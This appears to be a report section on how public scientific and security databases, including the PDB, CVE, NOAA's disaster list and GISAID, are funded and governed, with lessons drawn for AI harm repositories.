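The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It began in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1998 a consortium of American institutions that included Rutgers University took over responsibility for it. Unlike BIND, the archive stayed public after the transfer.

In 2003, centres in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed to maintain a single archive. They follow common rules for new entries and release the same data for free, but each raises its own money, mostly from funders in its own region. If American funding ended, the other two centres would still have a complete, current archive and staff who knew how to run it, though they would need more money to take over the American centre's share of the checking.

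Scientists deposit new entries in the PDB because journals generally won't publish a new protein structure unless its authors have done so. This is much stronger support than BIND got from its 77 journals, which had agreed only to print its reference numbers. The PDB's reliance on deposits would also have made it a poor candidate for licences like Swiss-Prot's. Swiss-Prot argued in its own notice that collections such as the PDB had to stay in the public domain because scientists had submitted the original data to a public archive.

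The PDB's arrangement spreads the cost among countries without requiring a shared fund. Getting funders to plan together has proved harder. In 2006, Nature Biotechnology called for the major agencies to meet and agree on long-term support for the most important databases. *Call for long-term view on 'dire' funding of biological research databases* (2010) reports that Bastow and Leonelli found no workable long-term model had emerged. They objected to funders treating databases either as research that must keep proving its novelty or as a cheap service that users could pay for.

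The Global Biodata Coalition is the main attempt to solve this problem. It brings research funders together, but each funder still decides what to spend, and many of the databases the coalition considers most important still rely on US federal money. Like the users in Olson's theory, governments are tempted to let others pay, because their scientists can use an open database even if another country funds it.

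### Which models suit a record that names companies

| Database | Main income after the change | What people can use without paying | Exposure to one payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot, 1998 to 2004 | Public money and company licences | Everything, for nonprofit users | Moderate |
| UniProt | Large public grants | Everything | High |
| BIND after its sale | Its owner's business | A limited edition, for registered users | Complete |
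| TAIR | Subscriptions | Most data after a year, and a few new pages | Fairly low |
| KEGG | Subscriptions and some grants | Browsing, for academics | Moderate |
| FlyBase | A US grant, with donations for Cambridge | Everything | High |
| PDB | Separate funders for each region | Everything | Low for the archive, higher for each centre |

The ratings in the last column are rough, because most of these databases don't publish each payer's share in a comparable form. The cases are also famous, several of them because they survived.

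A more serious problem with the comparison to AI harm repositories is that hardly anyone who paid for these databases stood to gain from a false entry, whereas an AI developer might. The histories are therefore good evidence about money and access, but little evidence about whether a steward can resist pressure over content. A closer comparison is the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's collection of reports on drug side effects and earns money from sales to the drug industry.

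Swiss-Prot's licence is still the most promising of the paid models. It charged companies for commercial use but let other readers see everything, and companies that paid didn't get earlier or better data. If 120 insurers, hospitals and AI companies each paid a harm repository $5,000 a year, it would earn $600,000, and an angry company that left would reduce that by less than 1%. Published prices would also leave less room for private bargaining than individual sponsorship deals do.

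An AI harm repository would need to make some changes to the funding models these databases used. Swiss-Prot's ban on modified copies would prevent a successor from correcting old records. Collecting access logs could expose an employee of an AI company who was reading about similar failures before deciding whether to report one. The repository's steward would also have less to sell, because copyright usually protects the wording of an incident record but not the facts, which a compliance firm could collect from the same news articles.

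A delay like TAIR's would do more damage in a harm repository than in plant science, because a supplier might have replaced its AI model before the public could read about the model's failures. Someone harmed by an AI system might also have to pay to read the record of their own case. Under KEGG's restriction, anyone could still open a single record, but without a bulk download it would be impractical to compare the hundreds of titles and dates needed to check whether an editor treats sponsors more gently.

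A sale like BIND's would be particularly dangerous for a failing harm repository, because the highest bidder could be a company that appears in it. The steward could reduce this risk in advance by giving the public a permanent licence to the data and committing to transfer the repository only to another nonprofit. A buyer of the AI Incident Database, for example, couldn't erase copies that others had downloaded, but it could take over the name and web address and decide what to add.

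FlyBase's experience suggests checking how money reaches a repository as well as who provides it. A repository with ten loyal donors might still temporarily lose access to all their donations if these arrive through a single university or charity that gets into trouble. The AI Incident Database's fiscal sponsor is one such intermediary.

The PDB's shared archive would suit a harm repository well. Three independent hosts with separate funders could each hold the full set of records, and readers could compare them to check whether one host had quietly softened a title. The hosts would disagree more often than the PDB's centres do, because deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a death takes more judgement than checking the format of a protein structure. They could publish their disagreements next to the record instead of having to agree on a single verdict.

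The PDB's supply of new entries would be much harder to reproduce. Scientists deposit protein structures to publish their papers, but an AI company gains nothing comparable from reporting how its product hurt someone. Unless the law required companies to report harms, a harm repository would still need editors to find most of its cases, and money to pay them every year.

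## Public records that depended on one government

Funders in three regions support the Protein Data Bank, so none of them could easily close it alone. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which keeps the world's main numbered list of software flaws, has relied on US government funding since 1999. Its entries name companies' products and describe their flaws, which makes it more like an AI harm repository than the Protein Data Bank is. In April 2025, CVE came within a day of taking no new entries.

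### How a software flaw gets its number

Before CVE, security tools each had their own names for flaws. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) quotes an example from the paper that proposed CVE. A database, a scanning tool and an official warning all covered the same 1991 flaw under different names, and readers had to compare the descriptions to tell that it was the same one. Now a single label, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a flaw in Windows, works everywhere.

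The organisations that hand out these labels are called CVE Numbering Authorities. Most are software companies that number flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams or security researchers.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's email program can report it to the company. If the company is a numbering authority, it judges whether the flaw is real, reserves a number and publishes a short record. If no authority covers the program, the researcher can apply for a number from MITRE, the nonprofit that operates CVE. Outsiders can challenge a late entry through the CVE Program's form for reporting numbers that are in public use but have no record.

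MITRE once decided on every record itself but couldn't keep up as the yearly total grew from dozens to tens of thousands. By August 2026, more than 530 organisations could issue numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). This spreads the work among organisations that pay their own staff.

Companies often write the entries about flaws in their own products. A developer can fix a flaw without recording it, and Leiserson and colleagues report that cloud providers have been inconsistent about what they disclose. A company can also put several flaws under one number, which makes its product look less faulty. The AI Incident Database's editors face a similar choice when they merge events, but they don't work for the companies involved.

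The CVE board discussed such bundled records in September 2026. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list plans for a vote on requiring separate numbers, and plans for penalties that start with a notice and may end in removal from the programme. The minutes describe bundling as a problem for people who use the data, and contain no accusation that anyone is hiding flaws.

### Who controls the list

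The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays for CVE. The CVE board is not in charge of the program, though it appears to be.

| Body | What it controls | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | The money, and 3 of the board's 24 seats | Doesn't run the list day to day or appoint the board |
| MITRE | The website, the software and final operating decisions | Works under a contract with CISA |
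| CVE board | Advice on strategy and rules | Can't compel MITRE to act |
| Numbering authorities | Which flaws in their area get a record, and how they describe them | Must follow the programme's rules |

Full members of the board have no fixed terms, and several have served since 1999. Some members work for companies, such as Microsoft and Broadcom, whose products appear in the list. The United States is the only government with seats.

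Outsiders can download all the records in bulk, which gives them much of what a right to copy and continue the records would. But MITRE owns the CVE trademark, so a successor might have to use another name. Leiserson and colleagues also say that CISA should disclose more about the programme's budget and intellectual property. Until it does, a successor can't be sure what it could take over or what that would cost.

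### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

Many people read CVE records through the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 2005. NIST adds a severity score, the type of coding error and a standard product name to records that others create. A hospital with thousands of computers can then search for flaws that affect its equipment and decide which to fix first.

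In early 2024 a contract for staff who did this work lapsed, and many new records went without the additions. NIST later found more money, but still had a backlog in 2025. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so a team of constant size would have fallen behind even without the lapse.

The NVD's website still worked during the failure, and records kept arriving. A survey that only tested web addresses, as some surveys of biology databases have done, would have missed the problem.

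Leiserson and colleagues ask whether software makers should supply the missing details. That makes sense for product names and version numbers, which the makers know best, but companies have a reason to understate the severity of their own flaws.

### The contract that almost ran out

On 15 April 2025 MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the board in a letter, which leaked almost immediately, that the contract for running CVE would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but that nobody would add new flaws after 16 April.

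Within hours, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025), an account by a board member, says that funding continued without interruption. But CVE had no other funder and no reserves.

A CISA official later blamed the delay on a broad review of contracts. Contracts across the department were running late under a new secretary, which fits that explanation. But several people told KrebsOnSecurity that CVE's budget had also stayed unsettled until the last minute in earlier years, so the review may have exposed an existing weakness.

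The CVE board knew little about the program's funding. Six weeks after the scare, its members agreed to collect questions about it and send them to CISA, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). In June, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) and colleagues from another committee asked Congress's audit office to review CVE and the NVD.

### Rival plans for paying and voting

On 16 April a group of board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had formed in 2024 to take over the programme. They argued that relying on a single government sponsor threatened the programme's survival and neutrality. The foundation's treasurer, Pete Allor, wanted governments to contribute without getting a veto. In October 2025 he told CyberScoop that he expected backers to come forward publicly within weeks (*Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program*, 2025).

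European organisations took two different approaches:

- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Vulnerability Database. It adds information for European users but relies on CVE's numbers.
- A response centre in Luxembourg, CIRCL, runs the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE). It accepts existing CVE numbers, but independent organisations can also issue their own, even for flaws that CVE would cover.

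If CVE stopped, ENISA's database would lose its supply of new numbers, while the Luxembourg system could keep issuing its own. However, it can also give a second number to a flaw that already has one.

The most detailed plan came from Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They propose turning CVE into a Global Vulnerability Catalog, a new legal entity that would keep all the existing records and numbers. It would only number and list flaws, while national programmes would handle other work, such as warning local companies about attacks.

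The catalogue's new board, unlike the current one, would be legally responsible for the organisation. It would have a fixed size and clear terms, and would give other governments, software makers, users and researchers a say. Independent auditors could check the catalogue for fairness, neutrality and security.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Companies could contribute if no small group of them supplied too much and nobody tied a payment to the catalogue's decisions. Leiserson and colleagues have a good reason for keeping industry money secondary. A software company has little incentive to pay for a fair list that its competitors can use for free. If paying does give it an advantage, the list's maintainers are probably treating its flaws more leniently. Leiserson and colleagues see less danger in money from companies that only use the list, because those companies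 benefit from accurate records, though such gifts may not last.

The proposals for dividing the bill among governments are less convincing. One option is to tie dues to board seats, but this would let governments buy votes, which Allor wanted to avoid. Another is to charge according to how often something appears in the catalogue. The details are missing, but if a country paid more whenever its software companies recorded more flaws, its government would have a reason to discourage recording. An AI harm repository that charged developers per incident would likewise give them a reason to discourage reporting.

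Lord and Zabierek used to work at CISA, and Leiserson was a White House cybersecurity official. They know the system well, but they may be more inclined than a foreign critic to keep the US government involved. Their plan does assume that Washington will lead the change.

### What changed in 2026

CISA wanted to keep control of the CVE Program. In September 2025 it promised free and open data and "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship". *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, a blog post by Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in its headline that the job of leading CVE "belongs to CISA".

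By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. In January the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension ran out. Sources quoted in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) said that CVE, which had competed for leftover money, now had a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor called this a huge change, and the CVE Foundation began to rethink its plans.

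The new arrangement makes an accidental lapse less likely, but CVE still depends on one government. CISA has lost staff and money, and a later administration could remove the protected budget line. Few outsiders can judge how safe the arrangement is, because MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections. A freedom-of-information request for the contract was also still unanswered as of March 2026.

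Estimates of that number vary. CyberScoop's sources gave yearly figures of $25 million and $60 million, and KrebsOnSecurity found about $40 million in public contract data for the previous year. According to Barsoum's letter, the contract also covered related programmes, so the estimates may differ partly because they count different things.

The difference between the cost estimates matters to anyone who wants to replace the US government as sole funder. If 20 governments each paid $1 million a year, they would cover four-fifths of the lowest estimate but only a third of the highest. CVE was on course for 96,000 new records in 2026, according to *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). At that volume, the estimates work out at roughly $260 to $625 a record, excluding the numbering authorities' own staff.

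Two Democratic members of Congress tried to give CVE a firmer legal basis through an amendment to the yearly defence bill. A member of the CVE board, Tod Beardsley, explained it for the security company runZero (2026). These were its main changes:

| | Current arrangement | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | MITRE operates CVE with CISA's money | CISA operates CVE |
| Board | 24 seats, mostly without terms, advisory | 15 seats with the power to set policy |
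| Choosing members | CISA appoints nobody | CISA's director appoints the rotating members, and can remove members only for causes such as neglect |
| Other governments | No seats | Eligible for rotating seats |
| Money | Year by year | Funds that don't expire at the end of the year, and voluntary foreign contributions |

The amendment would have given the board real power and CISA more say over who sat on it. Beardsley, who used to work at CISA, liked the idea of a board that could finally make MITRE raise its standards. But he worried that an explicitly American list would drive other countries to build their own, and admitted he might lose his seat.

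The House never voted on the proposal. Beardsley wrote that it was part of a package of amendments, and that the House rejected the rules for debating that package on 30 June. Government Executive later reported that the Rules Committee hadn't selected the proposal for a vote. Both accounts could be right if the committee dropped the proposal when it drew up new rules in July.

Discussing the proposal at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's work on software flaws, welcomed legal recognition for CVE but warned against rules that prescribed too much. CISA planned a trial in which AI companies would number flaws that their own models found, and CVE might need AI experts in its leadership. For example, a law that fixed who could sit on the board might make it hard to add them. Her concern is reasonable, but CISA also has an interest in keeping its freedom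 to act.

CISA's framework for better records, published on 23 September, covers governance, participation, data systems and the records themselves. Starks found experts who supported these goals but doubted the details. One said that a growing share of new records had no machine-readable product name, and that the plan would do nothing about it. Another pointed out that CISA could already measure much of what it planned to track, but hadn't published the results.

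Cerkovnik was due to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA was therefore losing one of the people who knew CVE best just as work to improve it began. Some of the growth went to the numbering authorities instead. On 12 November the OpenJS Foundation announced that it now issued all CVE numbers for Node.js, a widely used programming tool.

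### One list or several

An administrative delay almost stopped CVE, so critics of the US arrangement have strong evidence that relying on one funder is dangerous. They also raise concerns about trust. According to CSO Online's source, some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a body funded by the US government, and people have discussed changing an EU law to refer to ENISA's numbers instead of CVE's.

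Defenders of a single list reply that a name is useful only if everyone uses it. Translating between every pair of ten independently numbered lists takes 45 tables, but none are needed if all ten cite the same CVE number for each flaw. Leiserson and colleagues expect rival numbers to hurt small organisations most, because they have the fewest resources for the extra work. They add that independent issuers are less likely to notice when they have numbered the same flaw twice.

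These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the number of funders and the number of lists can be chosen separately. Ten governments could pay for one list, and several databases can share one set of ID numbers, as ENISA's database already does with CVE numbers.

The harder disagreement is over whether governments should get a vote. Allor wanted governments to pay without controlling the list, but a government that gets no say may prefer to build its own. Leiserson told CyberScoop that governments pose the greatest risk of fragmentation, so he would give them a place in the organisation. That should keep more of them inside, but each could then threaten to leave in order to get its way on what the list contains. Capping each government's contribution would reduce this danger but not remove it, because a large country that paid only 5% of the budget could still start a rival list.

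It is also unclear how much damage rival lists would do. The warnings rest mainly on reasoning and on experience from before 1999, when defenders had less software to translate between names automatically. None includes a count of flaws that people missed because rival lists numbered them differently. Some experts doubt that even a lapse would be disastrous. Ben Edwards of the security company Bitsight told CyberScoop that much of CVE's infrastructure is open, and that others would take over if the U.S. government lost interest.

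An organisation could prepare for that without starting a competing list now. The security company VulnCheck, for example, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them if the system faltered. ENISA is gradually taking on more of CVE's work, and it wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top of the network of numbering authorities. This spreads the knowledge of how to run the list, but not yet the cost of running it.

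AI harm repositories would benefit from using the same ID number for each event, so that readers could compare their descriptions more easily. But they have less reason to merge into one list, because their records involve more judgement than those in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. A single repository would hide disagreements, and a funder who wanted softer wording would have only one organisation to persuade.

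### A disaster record that the government stopped

For decades the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of American weather and climate disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. In May 2025 NOAA announced it would stop updating the database, citing changing priorities, legal mandates and staffing. The records for 1980 to 2024 stayed online.

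Climate Central, a nonprofit that researches climate change and explains it to the public, revived the list in October. It could continue the series because the old records were public and it had hired Adam Smith, the scientist who led the work at NOAA. The first update listed 14 such disasters in the first half of 2025, which together caused about $101 billion in damage.

People who reject climate science may find it easier to dismiss the count now that it comes from Climate Central, a nonprofit concerned with climate change, rather than a federal agency, even if the methods are the same. The record is no longer subject to one government's decision, but it now depends on a smaller organisation that has to raise its own money. The move is too recent to show whether it will last.

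### Neglect, budget cuts or suppression

A record can stop because officials neglected it, needed to save money or disliked what it showed. These causes can look the same from outside at first, but they should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Neglect | Budget cuts | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else stopped | Unrelated work with the same paperwork problem | Other work of similar cost and value | Mostly records that embarrassed the government |
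| Reaction to protests | Officials fix the lapse | Officials welcome other funders | Officials refuse help or obstruct a successor |
| Old records | Stay online and go out of date | Stay online or move to an archive | Vanish or become harder to reach |
| Internal documents | Missed deadlines | Calculations of savings | Complaints about the findings |

The CVE scare looks most like neglect. Other contracts in the same department were late, the old records would have stayed online, and CISA acted within hours of the protests. The NVD's trouble in 2024 also began with a lapsed contract, and the large number of new flaws then made it hard to recover.

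The disaster database is harder to classify. NOAA was losing staff, and it left the old records online, which a government determined to hide them might not have done. But President Trump has repeatedly dismissed concern about climate change, and journalists often used the database to illustrate the costs of climate change, so his administration had a motive to end it. Ending it probably saved little for an agency that spends billions of dollars a year, since a nonprofit took over the work within months.

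Comparing what NOAA stopped with what it kept would provide the most useful evidence, because a motive alone isn't proof. Suppose an agency has 100 datasets, 20 of them politically awkward, and closes ten. If it chose at random, about two of the ten would be awkward, and there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance of six or more. Such a result would still need checking, because the awkward datasets might also have been the most expensive or the ones that no law required. Internal messages about the choice could settle the matter.

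An agency that really has to save money can also use the cuts to suppress records, starting with those its minister dislikes. Its budget documents will then be accurate but incomplete. Deliberate neglect is even harder to prove, because officials can leave posts empty and let the entries fall further behind without announcing anything. In a record of AI incidents, longer waits for cases that embarrassed the government's own departments could reveal this neglect, just as longer waits for cases involving a sponsor could reveal favouritism.

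## What happens when access is restricted

A steward can cut people off from a record even when its funding is secure and new entries keep arriving. This has happened at GISAID, a nonprofit with the world's largest database of genetic sequences from flu viruses and the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Scientists compare these sequences to spot new variants. Anyone can register for free, but GISAID can withdraw access and decides who gets the data in a convenient form.

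### The bargain behind GISAID

In 2006 many scientists and governments were reluctant to share data on H5N1, a deadly bird flu. Scientists feared that better-equipped laboratories would use their data to publish first. Governments in southeast Asia had seen others use their virus samples to develop vaccines without consulting them, and later couldn't afford those vaccines. Indonesia, which had the most human cases, stopped sharing samples that December (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017, *Data, disease and diplomacy*).

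That August, more than 70 scientists had proposed a compromise in a letter to the journal Nature. Members of a new group would share data with each other first, then move it to public archives within six months. The letter's first author was Peter Bogner, a former studio executive who had licensed media content. He later provided most of GISAID's start-up money and led about 18 months of negotiations over the detailed terms.

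The agreement that took effect in May 2008 had no automatic move to public archives. It relied on these terms instead:

- Contributors keep any rights they have in their data.
- Users prove who they are and accept the agreement.
- Users credit the contributors and make their best efforts to work with them.
- Users don't pass the data to anyone who hasn't registered.

Many contributors evidently liked these terms. In *222 Countries SARS CoV 2 data sharing* (2026), GISAID reports that the average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. This average seems to give Andorra, with a few hundred sequences, the same weight as the United States, so it overstates the share of all sequences found only in GISAID. *Mobilisation and analyses of publicly available SARS-CoV-2 data for pandemic responses* reports about 15 million sequences in GISAID and 6.5 million in open archives,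 with an unknown overlap.

Nobody knows how many of those sequences would have gone unshared without the agreement. Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett credit GISAID with building trust, but their evidence comes largely from interviews and documents, and some of the people they interviewed had helped create GISAID.

### How the same terms gave GISAID power over users

Under the agreement, contributors give GISAID and its users an irrevocable licence to their data, while GISAID gives each user a revocable one. This means a contributor can't easily take back a sequence, but a scientist can lose access to the database after building years of work on it.

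The ban on redistributing data also protects GISAID from competition. A rival can't copy the collection, so it has to persuade thousands of laboratories to submit their sequences again. In effect, only the laboratory that contributed a sequence can copy it to another repository.

In 2009, GISAID fell out with the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built its flu database, and both claimed to own the project, according to Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy*. The data still belonged to its contributors, so GISAID could move it to a new host in Germany with their consent. Users who fall out with GISAID cannot take the data elsewhere in this way.

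### The complaints of 2021 and 2023

In December 2020 Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked GISAID for an automatic data feed for a tool that displays mutations. She didn't get one, and she lost access to two packaged files she had been using. As Wadman (2021) reported in *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, she then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time. GISAID held more than 700,000, so a full copy took at least 70 downloads, which lacked most of the details about each sequence.

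A dozen scientists complained to Wadman about GISAID, describing unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. Many wouldn't give their names because they feared losing access. Twelve critics are too few to show how common these problems were among thousands of users, but their fear suggests that public complaints understate them. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), the abstract of the same report, adds that many critics blamed a secretive and controlling culture on Bogner.

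GISAID also had influential defenders. Soumya Swaminathan, then chief scientist of the World Health Organization, called it a "game-changer", according to the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. She now sits on the committee that appoints GISAID's scientific advisers.

In March 2023 an international group analysed sequences that China's disease control agency had put on GISAID. The sequences came from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. The group posted a report online, and on 21 March GISAID suspended the researchers' access, citing complaints about how they had used the data (GISAID, 2023). GISAID told Science Chronicle (2025) that the group had published despite knowing this would break the agreement. According to The Hindu, one of the researchers said they had sent GISAID proof that they had tried to collaborate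 with the Chinese team, and that GISAID had restored their access by the next day.

The agreement requires users to make "best efforts" to collaborate, but GISAID judges whether they have tried hard enough. GISAID also has a reason to favour contributors. The Hindu quotes the geneticist François Balloux as suggesting that keeping the Chinese agency's trust could matter more to GISAID than a faster analysis. That is speculation about motive, but it fits Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, since GISAID needs sequences from governments more than it needs any particular group of users.

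This episode is the closest parallel in GISAID's history to an AI harm repository. The data were relevant to how the pandemic began, and they came from an agency of a government with a stake in the answer. If AI companies contributed incident logs on similar terms, a company could complain when a researcher used its logs to criticise it, and the steward would have to choose between the company and the researcher.

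Journalists also questioned GISAID's finances and leadership. The Economist reported that many people understood Bogner to run most of the organisation himself, according to Naked Capitalism's *A Fragile Institutional Foundation Means Genomic Surveillance Is a Disaster Waiting to Happen*. In a statement that April, GISAID admitted that its governance hadn't kept up with its growth to more than 50 staff in 18 countries. It said donors and grantmakers checked it regularly, but it didn't name them or say how much they gave. In May, Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it was hard to trust an organisation that acted in "secretive and punitive" ways.

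### How four projects lost their data feeds

Registered users can search GISAID and download from it by hand. During the pandemic, it also gave some developers automatic feeds to run public dashboards. By January 2026, it had ended four of these feeds.

| Project | When the feed stopped | GISAID's reason | The developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist linked to COG-UK, a British sequencing group | Around January 2025 | Other people had his password, and data reached people without accounts | COG-UK members joined a public reply in February 2026 |
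| Outbreak.info | By February 2025 | The dashboard went weeks without an update | Staff and software changes had caused the gaps |
| Nextstrain | 1 October 2025 | Few people downloaded a related data package | The package was a by-product, and the website had many visitors |
| CoV-Spectrum | By December 2025 | Outsiders could rebuild full records through its interface | Nobody could download sequences in bulk |

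GISAID set out its reasons in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) and published emails to support them. It stresses that the developers lost only their feeds and could still use GISAID like everyone else.

As evidence against CoV-Spectrum, GISAID lists web addresses in *Individual Three redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) and explains how they let anyone rebuild records from Australia and Austria by combining a list of mutations with a reference sequence. CoV-Spectrum's denial was about bulk downloads, so both statements could be true in a narrow sense. But the developer had promised that nobody would be able to reconstruct the data.

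Nextstrain, whose website shows how viruses are related and spreading, is a weaker case. In its first email, GISAID pointed to 88 downloads of the package in seven months. Bedford and Neher replied for Nextstrain in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that the package existed only because GISAID wouldn't let them share the data themselves. Their website had more than 71,000 page views over the same seven months, according to a point-by-point exchange with GISAID that they published.

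The dates support them, since GISAID began the feed in January 2020 and Nextstrain didn't start supplying files for the package until May. In its own email, GISAID also mentions a global family tree of the virus that it had agreed to support in January.

Two weeks later, GISAID also accused Nextstrain of republishing its data and building dashboards without permission. Bedford admitted that in March 2020 he had posted details such as dates and locations, but said he had misunderstood the rules and removed them when GISAID objected. GISAID says that as early as 2022 it asked him to explain his use of its data. In its email ending the feed, GISAID mentioned unanswered questions from its lawyer, and Bedford replied that he had forgotten about them. These complaints may have merit, but in that email GISAID gave low downloads and limited resources as its reasons for ending the feed, not misuse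 of the data.

GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and send back the finished trees. Bedford and Neher objected because they changed the software constantly and wanted a clear line between their own analyses and other people's. The equivalent for a harm repository would be a steward offering to calculate whether it had been lenient with its sponsors, instead of giving critics the records. Nobody could check the result, even if the steward did the work honestly.

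GISAID says that Bedford accepted the offer and then never followed it up. It quotes his email of 27 October, in which he wrote that he would like to proceed. But in GISAID's *Individual Four redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), that sentence begins "In this case", and GISAID has cut out whatever came before it, so readers can't tell what conditions, if any, he set. Ten days after that email, Bedford and Neher publicly called the offer undesirable but remained open to a version of it.

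There was also an online rumour that GISAID had asked other projects for about $100,000 a year to continue their feeds. GISAID flatly denied this, and Bedford and Neher removed the claim from their post.

In February, *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) announced a shared reply with members of the other three projects. Bedford and Neher accused GISAID of rewriting history and assumed that their feed wouldn't return.

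GISAID grants feeds case by case. It told Nextstrain that nobody was entitled to one, and didn't answer when asked how developers could apply. GISAID says it treats all users equally, which may be true of ordinary accounts, but without published criteria for feeds, outsiders can't check whether it treats its critics like everyone else.

GISAID's appeals are heard by its Compliance Board, which consists of three retired lawyers and officials, according to GISAID's *Governance & Expertise*. Outbreak.info's developer lost his feed by 12 February 2025, appealed on 10 April and had lost the appeal by late May, as GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) shows. Jörg Paura signed a letter on the board's behalf defending the decision. Intellectual Property Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against Next Flu Pandemic* had earlier identified him as a board member of the association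 that runs GISAID. Even if he had left that post by 2025, a developer might doubt that he was independent.

GISAID gave the biologist linked to COG-UK no notice before stopping his feed. Its *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) contains a formal termination letter dated about a year later. Stopping the feed immediately was reasonable if strangers were using his password, but that doesn't explain why the letter took another year.

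### Why Nextstrain could continue

Nextstrain still updates a second set of coronavirus analyses every week. These use GenBank, a US government archive that exchanges data with partners in Europe and Japan. Anyone can download its sequences and pass them on, so Nextstrain didn't need permission to keep using them. But many countries submit mainly to GISAID, so these analyses have geographic gaps.

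Think Global Health (2025) argues that losing the feeds has critically weakened the world's ability to monitor new variants. This is mostly a judgement so far, because nobody has measured how much later scientists now notice a variant. Some public tracking with GISAID's data continues. In November, Honey (2026) published variant trends in *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis*, based on 19,109 GISAID sequences from samples collected since July.

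GenBank's openness also has drawbacks. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* points out that open archives help public health only if laboratories are comfortable submitting to them. A government that runs an archive could also cut its funding or block foreign users.

Pathoplexus, a scientist-led database that opened in 2024, tries to combine open and restricted access. Contributors can release a sequence openly at once or restrict its use for up to a year. During that time other scientists can see it but face limits on publishing work based on it. When the restriction ends, the sequence becomes open and goes to the public archives.

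| | GISAID | GenBank and its partners | Pathoplexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see released data | Registered users | Anyone | Anyone |
| What contributors get | Credit, a duty on users to seek collaboration, and continuing rights | The option to keep data private until they publish | Up to a year of limits on how others publish |
| When others can pass the data on freely | Never, under the standard terms | On release | Within a year |
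| What a banned user could still use | Data from other sources | Copies held elsewhere | Copies of everything already open |

Pathoplexus's software is also open, so another group could run its own version. But Think Global Health describes Pathoplexus as growing slowly and in need of money, and it hasn't faced anything like the COVID-19 pandemic. Its terms are promising, but nobody knows whether governments as wary as Indonesia was in 2006 would accept them.

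### What happened when other data became free

Studies of other databases have measured how restrictions affect research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted redistribution, although academics could use the data for non-commercial research. These limits lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced the same genes by 2003 and released them freely.

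Williams compared about 1,700 Celera genes with genes that had always been public. She counted later studies linking each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced this research and test development by roughly 20% to 30%.

Williams also tracked Celera's genes over time to check whether scientists had been less interested in them to begin with. Research on these genes increased once the restrictions ended, but it didn't fully catch up with research on genes that had been public from the start, so even a temporary restriction had a lasting effect.

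Other restrictions may do less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no sizeable effect on later research on average. The results for gene patents and Celera may differ because a patent application publishes the information while limiting some uses of it, whereas Celera limited access to the data itself. The studies didn't test this explanation directly.

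A second comparison is Landsat, a series of US satellites that photograph the Earth. A private company once charged up to about $4,400 for an image. The government later took over sales and charged about $600, then made the whole archive free in 2008. Users then downloaded about 5,700 images a day, compared with the roughly 53 a day that the US Geological Survey had sold in its best year.

Download counts exaggerate the benefit, because people take more of anything that is free and because faster computers also made it easier to process many images. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan therefore looked at research output in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020). They matched about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places on Earth and found that cheaper, less restricted images led to more and better research. Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions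 gained most, and many of the newcomers studied neglected regions near their homes.

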